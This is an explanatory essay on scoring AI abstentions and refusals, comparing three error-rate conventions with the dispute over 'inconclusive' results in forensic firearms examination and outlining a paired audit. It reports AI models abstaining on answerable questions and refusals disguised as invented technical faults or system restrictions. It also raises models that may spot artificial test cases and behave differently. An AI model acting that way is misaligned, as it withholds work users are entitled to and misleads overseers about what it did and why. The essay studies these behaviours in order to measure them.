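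Models rarely claim inability when they refuse openly harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that 1% of refusals cited a lack of ability, 70% cited ethics, 6% cited policy, and 23% gave no reason. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. An unexplained refusal leaves the user to guess whether trying again would help, though it makes no false claim. Disguised refusals may be more common on topics such as a provider's reputation, where an ethical objection would sound odd.

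A company may have a good reason to hide even the existence of a contract. Its assistant can protect that secret by replying "I can't help with that", without inventing a technical fault. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that handle customers' claims. An agent that correctly denies a refund still makes a false statement if it invents a system restriction to explain the denial.

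### How common over-abstention is

Measured rates range from almost zero to more than half. The highest come from *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. One version of each question included the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". In the other version, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one. Eight models answered each version three times.

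The table shows four of the models. The shares of right and wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the study's combined scores.

| Model | Right, answer present | Wrong, answer present | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
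| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is present. That seems too strict, because the models had neither the papers nor a search tool, so a model that had never learned a finding lacked the information it needed to answer. Compared with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Astra gave 24 fewer right answers per hundred questions but also 39 fewer wrong ones, a trade many users would accept.

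Astra did worse when the right answer was missing. It had chosen that answer about 34% of the time when it was available, yet removing it raised abstention by only 11 percentage points, so the model seems to have often chosen another option instead. The wording may partly explain this, since "I abstain" doesn't mean the same as "none of these is right". No Arctic specialist checked the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options may also be defensible.

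*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found almost the reverse. Agents wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only 1 of 1,440 runs on solvable planning tasks, but they recognized that the task was impossible in only 32 of 360 runs on unsolvable ones. The models included GPT-4o, so newer agents may do better, but the result shows that a low over-abstention rate can mean that a system hardly ever abstains.

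In a small test with 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that telling GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked evidence eliminated its unsupported answers. It also made the model abstain on 10% of the answerable questions.

### The dispute over "inconclusive" in firearms examination

How a test scores an abstention strongly affects whether these systems look safe or useless. Forensic scientists have argued over the same problem for years. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to determine whether the same gun fired them. They can report an identification (a match), an elimination (no match), or an inconclusive result.

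*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014), conducted for the US government, tested 218 examiners. On 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, examiners reported 22 false matches, 735 inconclusive results and 1,421 eliminations. If an inconclusive result counts as correct, the error rate is 22/2,178, or 1.0%. If it doesn't count at all, the rate is 22/1,443, or 1.5%. If it counts as an error, the rate is 757/2,178, or 34.8%.

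The same choice has large effects elsewhere. The table covers only comparisons where the two items came from different sources.

| Study | Inconclusive is correct | Inconclusive is left out | Inconclusive is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases, 2014 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Bullets, 2022, examiners who made eliminations | 0.8% | 1.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, 2023 proficiency test | 19% | 37% | 68% |

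*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) provides the figures for fingerprints and for the 2022 bullets. The 2022 study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), estimated a false-match rate of 0.656% for bullets. Some of its examiners never eliminated a match on the basis of fine marks. For that group, the false-match rate is 0.4% if inconclusive results count as correct, but 100% if they are left out, because the group's few definite answers were all false matches.

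The last row uses the counts in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) but leaves out one very easy comparison. None of the bullets matched, but the company that ran the test accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common response.

Baldwin and colleagues followed the examiners' professional guidelines, which allow "inconclusive" when the marks are insufficient. This rule is reasonable for a damaged bullet, but it lets an examiner avoid every error by never reaching a conclusion. In the study, 45 examiners called all ten of their different-gun comparisons inconclusive, and 96 called none inconclusive. The comparisons were similar enough that the examiners must have been applying different standards.

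Maria Cuellar, a statistician, says in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) that a student who answered "inconclusive" on an exam wouldn't get credit. Denying credit is fair if the evidence supports an answer, but harsh if nobody could have reached one.

Biedermann's *'Inconclusives'* argues that an inconclusive result in a bullet comparison is neither correct nor an error. The examiner has made no claim about whether the bullets match, so there is nothing to compare with the truth. Calling the result an error assumes the examiner should have given another answer, which is a value judgment.

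Still, some examiners probably knew more than they reported. Smith and Wells found that examiners called 32% of true mismatches inconclusive but only 1% of true matches, according to Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*. If poor marks were the only reason, the two percentages should be closer. Part of the gap is due to policy. Luby and Kadane note that the FBI doesn't let its examiners rule out a match from fine marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model. An accounts assistant told never to reject an invoice could produce the same pattern by reporting "inconclusive" for every invoice over the cap.

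People may also choose "inconclusive" to protect their scores. A Houston laboratory mixed test samples into ordinary casework. Undark reports that examiners who recognized a sample as a test were 43.5% more likely to call it inconclusive. Only a few examiners recognized the tests, other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation.

### What AI testers can borrow

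Luby and Kadane propose estimating how much of the disagreement comes from the examiners and how much from the items. They calculate how widely the inconclusive rate varies among examiners and among items, then take:

examiner share = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

If two of eight examiners call everything inconclusive and the others call nothing inconclusive, the share is 100%. If every examiner calls the same one of four items inconclusive, the share is 0%. For matching fingerprints, the share was 6.5%, which suggests that most inconclusive results came from poor prints. For non-matching bullets, the share was 74% among examiners who made eliminations.

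A developer could run several models on the same contracts and make the same calculation. If every model returns "inconclusive" for a contract, the contract may have a real gap. If only one model does, the fault is more likely in that model. Agreement wouldn't prove that the contract has a gap, though, because models with similar training may make the same mistake.

Researchers at the US standards institute NIST suggest asking whether the examiner followed an approved method. According to Reed's *Texas Forensic Science Commission Supports NIST Recommendations*, they consider error rates alone misleading when a method allows more than two outcomes. For an AI system, this means checking whether it searched where the missing item could be. An assistant that never opened the contract hasn't followed the method, even if page 7 turns out to be missing.

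Unlike a court, AI testers can also build cases in which they know whether the evidence is sufficient, which largely answers Biedermann's objection. If the complete contract states the cap and the assistant has every payment, testers have a factual basis for concluding that it should have answered.

### Three error rates for one assistant

Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions, all answerable from the documents it has. It answers 70 correctly, gets 5 wrong, and calls 25 inconclusive. Its error rate is 5% if the inconclusive outputs count as correct, 5/75, or 6.7%, if they are left out, and 30% if they count as errors.

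Each figure is useful for a different purpose. The 5% is the chance that a clerk who asks a question gets a false answer. The 6.7% is the chance that an answer the clerk receives is false. The 30% is the chance that the clerk leaves without the right answer. Counting each inconclusive output as half an error would give 17.5%, but that figure has no such plain meaning.

None of these rates works as the only target. Suppose a developer makes the assistant guess on the 25 questions where it withheld an answer, and it gets 10 right. The table compares that version with an assistant that answers only the 10 easiest questions.

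| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Counted as correct | Left out | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 5 | 25 | 5% | 6.7% | 30% |
| Guesses on the rest | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Answers ten questions | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Counting inconclusive outputs as errors makes guessing look like an improvement, even though guessing quadruples the false answers. Under the other two rules, the assistant that hardly answers anything looks best. A developer should publish all three counts, which also give the coverage (75%, 100% and 10%).

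### A paired audit

These rates apply to questions known to be answerable. In ordinary use, some inconclusive outputs are right, so an audit has to test both answerable and unanswerable questions. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (2025) recommends roughly equal numbers of each. A stricter audit uses matched pairs of complete and incomplete contracts, checks whether the gap the assistant names is real, and reruns the case with the item it asked for.

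The auditor runs the two versions of a contract in separate conversations so the assistant can't copy the cap from one to the other. A pair passes only if the assistant answers the complete version correctly and reports the gap in the incomplete one. If the assistant succeeds on 70 of 100 complete contracts and 80 of 100 incomplete ones, from 50 to 70 pairs may pass, so the two scores alone don't determine the number of passing pairs. If the assistant gives the same inconclusive output for both versions, the missing page probably had no effect on the reply.

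Not every test checks whether the agent correctly identifies what is missing. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) instructs agents to write "STOP" and name what is missing, but the verdict depends on whether they write "STOP" or an equivalent phrase. An agent could name the wrong tool and still get credit for recognizing that the task was impossible.

*OmniSmartHome* (2026), a test of agents that control household devices, is stricter. If a request can't be carried out, the agent must say so clearly and give the right reason. It must not claim to have changed anything, and its factual statements must agree with what its tools returned. A correct reason in different words still passes.

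If the assistant asks for another item after the auditor supplies the first, the auditor has to check whether the contract had a second gap or the new request is unnecessary.

For inconclusive outputs on complete contracts, the cause determines the repair:

| The assistant's explanation | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|
| It has no access to the archive | The list of tools and the record of its calls |
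| It can't confirm that an amendment is real | Whether the source opens |
| It has run out of time | The time it used and the limit |
| It has no information about the supplier | Whether a cleared user gets an answer to the same question |

If a cleared user gets the answer, the first reply was probably a refusal presented as inability.

Test cases should also resemble real work. At the Houston laboratory, one examiner recognized a planted sample because the gun smelled too old, and a model might likewise recognize an artificial contract and behave differently. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, the laboratory also requires examiners to record the reason for an inconclusive result, and a second examiner then checks the decision. An AI company could easily have a person do the same for a sample of inconclusive outputs. Scurich and Albright would add that the second reviewer shouldn't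 know the first one's conclusion, since people tend to confirm a decision they have already seen.

The audit needs enough cases to estimate how often the most serious mistake occurs. Even if an assistant gives no wrong answers in 100 independent cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for checking small invoices but not for deciding whether to send patients home.

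### Who bears the cost

In the invoice example, making the assistant guess added 15 wrong answers and removed 25 inconclusive outputs. If every wrong answer costs *W* and every false inconclusive costs *I*, guessing is better only when:

15 × *W* < 25 × *I*

A wrong answer must therefore cost less than about 1.7 times as much as a false inconclusive.

A drafting aid can easily meet that condition. If it guesses the wrong tone, the person affected sees the draft and can correct it, often faster than they could answer a question. An invented date or legal term is different, because the user may not notice it before sending the letter.

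In medical triage, which sorts patients by urgency, a wrong answer can send home someone who needs treatment and may have no way to detect the mistake. An unnecessary inconclusive output usually takes up only a few minutes of a nurse's time, so a triage tool should abstain much more readily when it would otherwise tell someone they can safely wait.

If the tool passes 100 extra patients a day to nurses who have time for 60, the other 40 have to wait, and some may be seriously ill. The harm from a false inconclusive therefore depends on staffing as well as the tool, so a hospital should measure the queue along with the errors.

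Staff also need to know how to treat an inconclusive output. Prosecutors may present an inconclusive firearms result as evidence of guilt, although the bullets may not match. A tired nurse could make the opposite mistake and read "inconclusive" as "nothing serious". The tool should show a safe next step with the output, such as an immediate assessment by a nurse.

Missing information also matters less when the safe action is already clear. A patient with crushing chest pain may not know which medicines they take. Waiting for a list would be dangerous, so a triage tool should send the patient to emergency care immediately and let the staff there ask about medicines.
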